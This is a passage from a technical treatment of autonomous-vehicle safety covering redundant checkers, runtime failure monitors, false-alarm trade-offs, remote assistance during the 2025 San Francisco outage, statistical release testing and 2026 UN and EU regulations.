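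Every extra channel that can make the car brake can also make it brake for nothing, with the risk of a rear-end collision. Shashua raised this in a 2025 talk. If the car brakes whenever any of three sensors demands it, unnecessary braking triples, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. Suppose each channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 clear scene in 1,000, with independent errors:

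| The car brakes if | Misses per million obstacles | False alarms per million clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel demands it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| either of two channels demands it | 1 | 2,000 |
| both of two channels demand it | 2,000 | 1 |
| any of three channels demands it | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| at least two of three channels demand it | 3 | 3 |

With two channels, developers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Majority voting among three channels reduces both, but shared causes of error would raise the error rates considerably.

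The effect of a false alarm also depends on how the car responds. Hanselaar and colleagues simulated a ghost pedestrian on a straight road. The design with a simple fallback braked at 8 m/s² and ended its trip. The two-channel Safety Shell braked at only 0.2 m/s² on average and continued, because its planners could steer around the supposed pedestrian. Waiting to see whether an alarm persists also filters out brief ghosts, but if the cyclist in the example is real, the car gets 3 metres closer during every 0.3 seconds of waiting.

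Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but fails when several plans are valid. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left, another plans to pass it on the right and a third plans to stop, there is no majority, though all three plans may be safe. A majority can also be wrong. In an example from Fu and colleagues, two channels plan to drive on while only one plans to stop for a child crossing the street. The arbiter should therefore check whether a plan is dangerous according to any channel's perception instead of counting how many channels agree on it.

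Mobileye's own approach uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The primary and the fallback each propose a plan, and the guardian only checks whether the primary's plan is valid. The car follows the primary's plan if it is valid and the fallback's plan otherwise. In the case of the missed cyclist, the primary plans to drive on, the guardian rejects that plan, and the car follows the fallback's plan to slow down.

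In this scheme, a wrong plan requires at least two of the three components to fail, as in a majority vote. If only the primary fails, the guardian rejects its plan, and if only the guardian fails, the car follows a sound plan from one of the other two. If the components err independently, each at a rate of ε, the combined error rate is therefore at most about 3ε². Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state this independence assumption. A guardian that reads the primary's object list would violate it, because both would miss any cyclist absent from the list.

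### Checkers for end-to-end models

RSS needs distances and speeds, which a network that turns images directly into a path may not supply. Developers can train the network to output an object list as well, but the list depends on many of the same internal layers as the path. If those layers miss a cyclist, both outputs are likely to be wrong. In the braking experiment by Cercola and colleagues, described earlier, the rule that made the model stop used the obstacle's exact position. A real car would have to get this position from a channel that still works when the model's perception fails.

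Mobileye gives its end-to-end model a minor role. Its system, described in *Compound AI*, has separate components for sensing, planning and acting. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz say their network also has an output that produces driving commands directly, but they regard it as a redundant component with a short time between failures. One reason they give is that a model trained on human driving learns common but wrong behavior, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign, so a separate rule has to reject it.

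Mobileye is now adding a layer that reasons about the wider situation. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that this slower layer sits above the one that analyses the surroundings and computes trajectories in real time. The real-time layer and its checks must still catch a missed cyclist.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a different arrangement for learned perception, in which several AI models run in parallel and a monitor excludes any model whose output is inconsistent before the software fuses the rest. A separate perception path without AI serves as a fallback. If one model misses the cyclist, the others outvote it, but if all except one miss the cyclist, a rule that excludes the outlier removes the only model that is right. The fallback path then has to detect the cyclist, and in fog it can do so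 only if its sensors still receive a signal from the bicycle.

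## Detecting unreliable outputs on the road and limiting operation

Separate channels can still miss the same cyclist. A runtime monitor checks for other signs that a model may be wrong, so that the car can slow down or stop in time. It has no labels to compare the output with, so it uses indirect evidence, such as the model's confidence, how similar the scene is to the training data, whether successive outputs are consistent, or how hard it is raining.

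### Confidence and disagreement

A detector's confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of detections that are right. Of all the boxes reported with 80% confidence, 80% should contain a real object. Neural networks are often overconfident, and developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score z by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers choose the temperature T that best fits labelled images kept out of training. A raw score of 3 gives a confidence of 95% if T is 1, but 82% if T is 2.

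Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot separate a wrong detection from a right one with the same score. A value of T chosen on daytime images may also leave the detector overconfident at night. A pedestrian the detector missed has no box, so there is no confidence score to check.

*TRIM* tested whether low confidence in a lidar detector's outputs warns of missed objects, using public driving recordings. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 15% of test frames. The monitor rated a frame as riskier the lower its highest confidence score was. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranked the frame with the miss as riskier only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with misses tend to be crowded, and a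 crowded frame usually contains some easy object with a high score.

Disagreement within an ensemble, described earlier as a way to choose training data, can also warn of unreliable outputs on the road. It has the same weakness in both uses, because the detectors may all miss the same pedestrian and therefore agree. *Connected Dependability Cage* compares models of different designs to reduce this risk. Its tests so far have been qualitative and did not include the automatic switch to the fallback path.

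### Unfamiliar scenes

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the driving model has had little training on such scenes.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked whether these alarms pick out dangerous plans. They took 100 plans by Alpamayo-1.5, the vision-language-action model discussed earlier, of which annotators judged 9 unsafe. They also collected 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes:

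| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Unsafe plans flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Planned path compared with stated manoeuvre | 7 | 18–38 | 7–10 |

The autoencoders missed most of the unsafe plans, even in the hazardous scenes. How odd a street looks may not reliably indicate whether it is easy to drive or will lead to a bad plan.

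In the last row, a language model compares the path and its position in the lane with the manoeuvre described in Alpamayo's explanation. The ranges cover four judging models. This check found far more of the unsafe plans, but at best only 7 of its 25 alarms were correct. Annotators had first removed a third of the original 150 plans because their explanations were unreliable, an advantage the check would not have on the road. It also can't detect an unsafe path that matches its explanation, as two of the nine unsafe paths did.

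### Consistency over time

A pedestrian who disappears from the object list in the middle of an open road is probably still there. A monitor can detect the disappearance by comparing successive outputs, but this comparison cannot reveal a pedestrian who never appeared on the list.

*TRIM* looks for subtler signs inside the detector. It summarises the activity in each channel of the detector's early and middle layers with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network estimates from four successive frames whether the detector has missed something. Using four frames instead of one raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 68.6% to 70.4%. The price of catching more misses was steep:

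| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Other frames that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the last setting, about 18% of the flagged frames contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames, so an alarm is almost no help in identifying misses. But the count includes every missed road user in the corridor, and many of those misses would not have led to a crash.

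The detector's internal activity can also look normal when the detector misses a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore checks that activity for mismatches with information from a separate, broadly trained model.

### Weather, light and road type

A car can also check directly whether it is in conditions its models can handle, using a rain sensor, the map, or the brightness and contrast of the camera image. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* derived such limits from data. It grouped driving images into ten sets of conditions by weather, street type, time of day and image quality, then excluded two sets in which a camera detector was unreliable: dark city streets on clear nights and certain overcast streets by day. The remaining conditions became the operational design domain (ODD) and covered 87% of the validation images.

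The study then tested whether monitors could use the same information to predict the hazardous misses that remained inside this ODD, which occurred in roughly 0.5% of frames. A neural network flagged about 85% of them, but it also flagged 77% of all frames needlessly. Two other standard methods did no better than random alarms. The study's own monitor flagged only 3% of frames needlessly but caught none of the hazardous misses. This contradicts the study's conclusion that the monitor reduces the remaining hazard. Weather and light can help decide where a detector should operate, but in this test they did little to predict individual misses.

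A condition monitor also has insufficiencies. In the Tesla case described at the beginning, NHTSA is examining whether the system fails to detect that glare or fog has degraded its cameras.

### Confident mistakes in ordinary scenes

Perception monitors cannot catch a planner that mishandles a correctly detected vehicle. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined crashes by the end-to-end planner DiffusionDrive in a photorealistic simulator and found that the model had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them.

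In the same study, the model missed the vehicle and crashed in 1.2% of runs, and missed it without crashing in 5.7%. A perfect monitor for missed vehicles would therefore have raised an alarm in about 4% of the runs that ended in a crash, and five out of six of its alarms would have come in runs without one. Most of the misses without a crash involved stationary vehicles, while misses of oncoming vehicles usually ended in a crash. The study counts a vehicle as detected if recall for it was at least 50% at distances between 5 and 35 metres, so some of the detections may have come too late to help.

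A monitor can detect planning errors if it is trained on driving that ended in failure. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on a planner's internal representations of other road users, its own motion and the map. The monitor predicts whether a collision or serious rule violation will follow within two seconds. It flagged 30–56% of the frames just before a failure, depending on the planner, with false alarms in 5% of the other frames. A simpler check for abrupt changes in the plan flagged 15–28% of the frames just before a failure.

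Liang and colleagues also report that at least one alarm preceded 50–73% of failures, with an average lead of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds if a missed failure counts as zero. These figures are less impressive than they look. The two seconds contain 40 simulation steps, and random alarms in 5% of them would precede

1 − 0.95^40 = 87%

of failures. The frame figures are better evidence that the monitor works. It also held up fairly well on new routes with its thresholds fixed in advance, where false alarms stayed between 2.7% and 6.4%. But a false-alarm rate of 5% still means three minutes of alarm in every hour of safe driving.

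*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) applies the same idea to Baidu's Apollo, because several small errors can cause a crash even if no single input looks unusual. Its monitor reads the messages from perception, prediction, planning and control. With both monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate, it recognised 30 to 38 percentage points more of the frames before a collision than the best existing monitor. Half of its warnings came at least 4.2 seconds before the collision in one type of scenario and at least 2.8 seconds before it in the other. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 1.9 seconds, so warnings this early leave time to stop. Both studies used simulators, where developers can produce as many crashes as the training requires.

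### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car mishandles 1 scene in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these scenes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. In a million scenes, the car mishandles 100 and the monitor catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or about 1 in 106. Catching all 100 would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

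A persistence check ignores an alarm unless it lasts for several successive frames, for example three. False alarms can persist too, because something like a strange billboard looks strange in every frame. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, a quarter of them last for three frames. If real alarms continue 95% of the time, the check keeps about 86 of the 95 real alarms. About 1 alarm in 30 is then real, which is an improvement, but most of the remaining alarms are still false. If every frame instead had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur once in a million scenes, and almost every remaining alarm would be real. The check also delays the response. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 metres while the check waits for two more frames.

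Whether 1 real alarm in 106 is good enough depends on the response. If p is the share of alarms that are real, B the harm that the response prevents in a real case and C the harm that it does in a false one, the response is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C

With the figures above, B has to be about 105 times C. Slowing down slightly can easily meet this condition, but stopping on a motorway may not.

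### What to do with an alarm

If each scene lasts ten seconds, the monitor above raises 3.6 false alarms per hour. Their cost in time varies enormously with the response:

| Response to every alarm | Time lost per false alarm | Time lost per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Slow from 15 to 12 m/s for five seconds | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Stop and wait 30 seconds for remote advice | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
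| Pull over for five minutes | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |

Even the mildest response, slowing down, helps because the braking distance at 12 m/s is 36% shorter than at 15 m/s. A graded system can therefore slow down at the first alarm and take stronger measures only if the alarm persists or another channel confirms it. It can also widen its safety margins by keeping further from parked cars or giving up an overtaking manoeuvre.

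If one function is unreliable, the car can switch to another that does not depend on it, such as the second driving channel described earlier. If there is a driver, the car can hand over control, but Fu and colleagues point out that the driver may have too little time to take over.

The planner must not be able to overrule a safety response. In a test scene in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a safety rule called for braking as animals crossed the road, but the software chose the original plan because it scored higher, and the car hit them. An uncertainty-based monitor raised no alarm in the same scene.

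Driverless cars can also request help from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote staff answer questions from the car, which can use or reject the advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The delay in each direction is typically 150 to 250 milliseconds, but a person also needs time to understand the scene, so remote advice suits a car that is already waiting rather than one about to crash. The car must also request the advice, and it does not do so when its software is wrong but has high confidence in its output.

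The number of staff limits how often cars can request help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request takes a minute, they can answer 4,200 an hour. If all 3,000 cars were driving and requested help at every false alarm in the example above, the staff would receive 10,800 requests an hour.

Outsiders cannot check how close real fleets come to this limit. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Remote staff can also give wrong advice. All seven companies claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

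Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to find a free space and may have to cross a lane to reach it, using the same perception that triggered the alarm. Stopping in the lane relies less on perception but makes the car an obstacle on the road. Both bring the car to a minimal risk condition, though the remaining risk depends on where it stops.

### Restricting trips in advance

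If developers know that a model is unreliable in certain conditions, they can exclude these from the ODD before a trip starts. A speed limit is often the least costly restriction. If the car detects pedestrians at a distance d, responds after ρ seconds and brakes at b, it can stop in time from at most

v = b(√(ρ² + 2d/b) − ρ)

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car with a detection range of 60 metres can drive at up to 72 km/h and still stop within that range. If fog reduces the range to 25 metres, the limit falls to 44 km/h. The car can still operate on city streets at that speed, but not on a motorway where other traffic drives twice as fast.

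Restricting where cars can drive by map can remove a large part of the service. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. The ban also covers the many kilometres of freeway without roadworks, because a narrower restriction would require Waymo to know where every construction zone is before a car gets there. Waymo still provides over half a million trips a week on city streets.

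Weather restrictions affect everyone in the area at once. Slashdot, citing CNBC, reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 because of a warning of possible flash floods. Waymo has also paused service elsewhere after its cars entered flooded streets.

The loss of service can be larger than the share of excluded conditions, because a trip is possible only if all of it lies within the ODD. Suppose 13% of one-kilometre stretches are outside the ODD, matching the share of images excluded in the study above. If these stretches are scattered at random, only 0.87^10, or 25%, of ten-kilometre trips remain possible. If they are all in one district or all fall at night, the loss is much closer to 13%. Conditions can also change during a trip, so the car needs a safe response when it reaches the edge of its ODD.

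### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

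City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stops, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as vehicles. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, some of which stopped more than once.

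People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo accepted responsibility for the poor communication. It said it had not stopped the service immediately because its protocol was to take passengers to their destinations.

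Requesting confirmation was a reasonable precaution for any single car, but it failed because the outage caused hundreds of cars to request it for the same reason. Suppose 800 cars share 70 remote staff and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car sends a request after every 15 minutes of driving, staff can start on it immediately and the car is stationary for one minute. If each car sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving, the staff cannot keep up. Each stop then lasts about 6.4 minutes, and about 450 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment.

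Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Waymo told Congress that some of its US staff can move a stopped car out of the lane at 2 mph, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had done so only in training.

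Waymo acknowledged that it had designed the confirmation procedure for a much smaller fleet. This looks like a specification insufficiency under ISO 21448, because the procedure did not allow for a shared cause that would make hundreds of cars request confirmation at once. Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting confirmation. This removes the backlog but also the human check, so the cars' software has to handle these junctions reliably enough on its own.

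The change also covers only one shared cause. In July 2026, holiday traffic brought Waymo cars to a standstill in San Francisco again, and this time some ran out of charge while idling and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

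## Testing whether a known insufficiency has become rare enough

Before releasing a fix, developers need evidence that the failure it addresses is now rarer than the limit they set, and that the fix has not caused new failures. Suppose a car failed to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips on an unlit road, and its developers have since retrained the detector. They accept this failure in at most 1 of 10,000 such encounters. Tests that can demonstrate such a low rate are expensive, so the developers start with cheaper ones that can quickly expose a bad fix.

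### From the original failure to the whole vehicle

The developers first run the old software on a simulated reconstruction of the incident. If it does not fail there, the reconstruction lacks something that mattered on the road, and a pass by the new software means little. Small differences in timing can also make the same software pass one run and fail the next. If the old software fails 6 of 10 runs, it has roughly a 40% chance of passing any single run, so one pass by the new software is weak evidence. Ten passes in a row are convincing, because unchanged software would pass all ten runs in only about 1 of every 10,000 such series.

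They then vary the speed, distance, lighting and clothing to find where the new software begins to fail. A fix that lets the detector find the pedestrian at 50 metres instead of 25 is an improvement, but it is not enough if the car needs 60. Hawkins lists ISO/PAS 8800's requirements for such tests, which include a pass/fail criterion for every test case and an appropriate mix of methods for choosing cases, such as boundary value analysis.

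One formula can set the criterion for a whole family of cases. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, do this for vehicles that cut in. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is longer than

t = v/(2b) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, b the braking (6 m/s² for most cars), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds.

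Developers next test the fix under conditions they did not use to tune it. These conditions become less informative with repeated use. If an ineffective version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The regression check described earlier then follows, and it should count new false alarms as well as new misses, because a detector that has become more sensitive to bright strips might now make the car brake for reflective posts. The EU tests cover a similar error by requiring that the car not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

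Whole-vehicle tests come last, because the tracker, planner or brakes can cancel out an improvement in the detector. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar order for approving vehicles in Singapore. A vehicle must pass a design review and then simulation before track and road tests. After approval, it uploads driving data so the authorities can keep monitoring it.

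Track tests can expose a bad fix but cannot establish a low failure rate. After ten passes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### The rule of three

If a car fails in a share p of encounters and the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

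(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the car meets such a pedestrian once per 1,000 miles, those encounters take 30 million miles of driving. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need three years.

A good car can also fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 encounters. Developers can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows a failure or two:

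| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Miles needed | Chance that a car ten times better than required passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30 million | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 47 million | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 63 million | 97% |

Testers have to choose the row before the test starts. If they extend the test whenever a failure occurs, a bad car gets extra chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

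The rule applies to a failure that developers can already recognise, whereas the Good–Turing estimate described earlier concerns causes they have not yet seen.

### When the count overstates the evidence

Encounters are often not independent. Suppose the 30,000 consist of 3,000 groups of ten, each with the same road worker in the same jacket on the same night. Survey statisticians correct for this with

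effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where m is the group size and c the correlation between outcomes within a group. If c is 0.5, the 30,000 encounters are worth about 5,500, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,800. A test without failures provides no data from which to estimate c, so the cautious choice is to count each group once. That gives a bound of 1 in 1,000.

The count can also be wrong. If the car logs an encounter only when its own perception system detects a pedestrian, a pedestrian it never detects and does not harm is left out of both the number of failures and the total number of encounters. Developers need an independent count, for example from an additional sensor or from people who review a sample of the recordings.

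If the software is updated during the test, only encounters after the update are direct evidence about the new version. Suppose the car completes 20,000 encounters with version 1 and 10,000 with version 2, all without a failure. The upper bound on version 2's failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, based on its own 10,000 encounters. The combined total limits only the average failure rate of the two versions, which can be low even when version 2 is poor if version 1 is very good.

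Developers can reuse the earlier evidence if the update cannot affect the function, as with a new payment screen. They can also replay the 20,000 recordings through version 2. If all its outputs are the same, the old results still apply, but wherever they differ, the developers have to continue the test in a simulator. Developers also have to know which version was running each time, and the EU rules on EUR-Lex require every recorded event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, to include the software version.

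### Testing hard cases more often

Most encounters are easy and provide little information. Importance sampling tests hard cases more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this:

r = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here r is the estimated failure rate on the road and n is the number of tests. The term f(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails test i and 0 if it passes. The terms p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the shares of encounters like xᵢ on the road and in the test, respectively.

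Suppose 1% of the encounters with reflective strips also involve rain and oncoming headlights. The car fails in 0.5% of these and never in the others, so its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000. In 10,000 randomly chosen encounters, about 100 are hard and the expected number of failures is 0.5, so the developers will probably see none. If they make half of the 10,000 tests hard ones, they can expect 25 failures. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is

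25 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 1 in 20,000

This is correct, and it rests on 25 failures that engineers can study.

The method depends on knowing how common the hard cases are. If they make up 2% of encounters instead of the assumed 1%, the true rate is twice the estimate. Cases that are underrepresented in the test or missing from it can also distort the estimate. If a case is 100 times as common on the road as in the test, a single failure in it has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate by 1 in 100. A case missing from the test adds nothing to the estimate, however often the car would fail in it.

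Developers also need evidence about the easy cases. If the car passes all 5,000 easy tests, its failure rate in easy cases could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is above the limit. Importance sampling therefore saves a lot of testing only if developers have another reason to trust the car in easy cases or can test those cases cheaply.

Simulating 30,000 encounters of 20 seconds each takes 167 hours of simulated driving, which 100 computers running in real time complete in under two hours. Ploeg and colleagues split recorded drives into elementary events, estimate the distributions of scenario parameters, and draw new scenarios mainly from the dangerous tails of those distributions. They then keep only the scenarios that are critical for the vehicle under test. Leaving out the others amounts to counting them as passes, so testers should run a sample of them to check.

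### How well simulation matches the road

Developers can measure the match by running the same scenes in the simulator and on a track. Suppose they do this for 100 scenes:

| | Crash on the track | No crash on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the simulator | 12 | 8 |
| No crash in the simulator | 3 | 77 |

The simulator's results match the real ones in 89 scenes, but it missed 3 of the 15 real crashes, which could lead to the release of a bad fix. Another 8 crashes occurred only in the simulator, and these waste engineers' time.

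The rule of three also applies to this comparison. If developers repeat 300 simulated passes on the track and all 300 pass again, up to 1% of simulated passes could still be failures in reality. A million simulated encounters without a crash are therefore not enough to establish a real failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Developers also need a physical reason to expect the simulator to be right in the cases they did not repeat on the track.

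Published evidence on how well simulation results match real ones is mostly indirect. Ploeg and colleagues present a procedure that uses simulation results to decide whether a vehicle proceeds to the track, but they don't measure how often simulation and track results agree. Comparisons between simulators are discouraging. In the junction study by Gao and colleagues, driving models did much worse in other simulators than in the one their developers had used, so the simulated rates cannot all be close to the real rate.

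Simulation probably matches reality less well for perception than for planning, because sensors are hard to simulate. For example, researchers found that two cars did not slow for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips but could not say why, so it is unclear which optical effects a simulator would have to include. Simulation is more convincing for testing whether the car stops in time once it has detected the pedestrian.

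### The stop-sign detector in fog

A robustness test gradually changes an input to find where a model stops meeting its requirement. Hawkins did this with the stop-sign detector by adding artificial haze to images. The selected model met the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The method, DeepCert, combines ordinary tests with formal verification, which can prove a result for a whole range of haze levels instead of only the levels engineers try.

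The test shows that the detector tolerates a moderate amount of this artificial haze. Such a test is useful for comparing candidate models, and a model that failed at 0.1 would not need an expensive test in real fog. But Hawkins does not convert the haze level into metres of visibility, so the test does not show how much real fog the detector can handle.

A simple calculation gives an idea. Assume that a haze level of 0.5 mixes every pixel equally with white, which leaves half of the image's contrast. Real fog removes more contrast from distant objects. If visibility V is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains, the share that remains at distance d is

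C = e^(−3d/V)

For a stop sign this gives:

| Visibility | Sign at 80 m | Sign at 40 m | Sign at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 100 m | 9% | 30% | 55% |
| 50 m | 1% | 9% | 30% |

The result at 0.5 covers only the cells with at least 50%. The detector has to find signs from 80 metres away, so under this assumption the test supports operation in light fog with visibility of 350 metres or more. With visibility of 100 metres, it covers signs only within about 23 metres. A car that detects a sign at that distance can stop in time from at most 42 km/h, according to the braking formula in the previous section with the same response time and wet-road braking.

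Even this is optimistic, because real fog also scatters light from headlamps and leaves droplets on the lens. The developers had also used mathematical fog models to create training images, so the detector may have learned to cope specifically with that kind of artificial fog. The score is also an average, so it can stay above 0.90 even if the detector misses the most distant signs.

Hawkins's stated aim was to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test does not show this, because it compares the detector with a threshold of 0.90 and not with people. The robustness requirement also covers "high" fog, and the detector fails the requirement if "high" means more than 0.5 on the haze scale. Hawkins mentions limiting operation to a certain level of fog as a possible response, but the car would then have to measure the fog reliably while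 driving.

Developers could test the detector in real fog by driving past several hundred signs at measured visibilities and comparing the miss rates with those in artificial haze of the same contrast.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until test results or analyses can support each one. For the reflective strips, the top claim might be that the car fails to brake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The claims supporting it would be that this limit is strict enough, that the tests represent real roads, that the failure rate in the tests was low enough, and that the fix did not make anything else worse.

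Hawkins builds the argument for the stop-sign detector in five parts: safety requirements, model requirements, data, model choice and verification. The fog test is part of the verification. Hoss and colleagues report that UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires claims about perception performance to include at least the rates of missed and false detections.

A safety case can be well organised and still wrong, because the people who write it want the system to pass. An assessor should therefore look for the steps that the evidence does not support:

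| Evidence in the safety case | What the assessor should ask |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30,000 encounters | Who counted them, how many separate places and nights do they cover, and did the software change? |
| A low rate from importance sampling | Where do the road frequencies come from, and which cases did the test leave out? |
| A million simulated passes | How many did the developers repeat on a track, and how did they choose them? |
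| The required score in artificial fog | What visibility does this correspond to, and did the training data use the same fog model? |
| A passed regression test | How many tests were there in each condition, and which objects does the new version miss that the old one found? |
| A successful final test | How many versions failed it before this one passed? |

The assessor should also run some tests that the developers did not choose. If the car fails one, repairing that case is not enough, because the failure casts doubt on how the developers selected their own tests.

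### What the rules require in late 2026

The first global rules for automated driving systems are complete but not yet in force under the main UN agreement. Countries approved them in Geneva on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 62 parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object.

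The 1998 agreement includes the United States and China. Its version is a template that each country decides whether to adopt. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to begin deciding after the vote, and to give their reason in writing if they cannot adopt the rules.

Both the UN Regulation and the GTR make the safety case central. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They are expected to use simulation, track tests and road tests, and regulators audit whether their scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said at a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety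 management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

This gives assessors wide discretion. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft, authorities would judge whether simulation evidence is suitable and could demand demonstrations or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment proposed in June that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

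The EU already has binding rules that are more specific. The text on EUR-Lex suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence before release.

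Manufacturers must also show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The per-scenario requirement matters for a known insufficiency because a good average could otherwise hide it. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and the manufacturer must show how well its simulation results correlate with physical test results.

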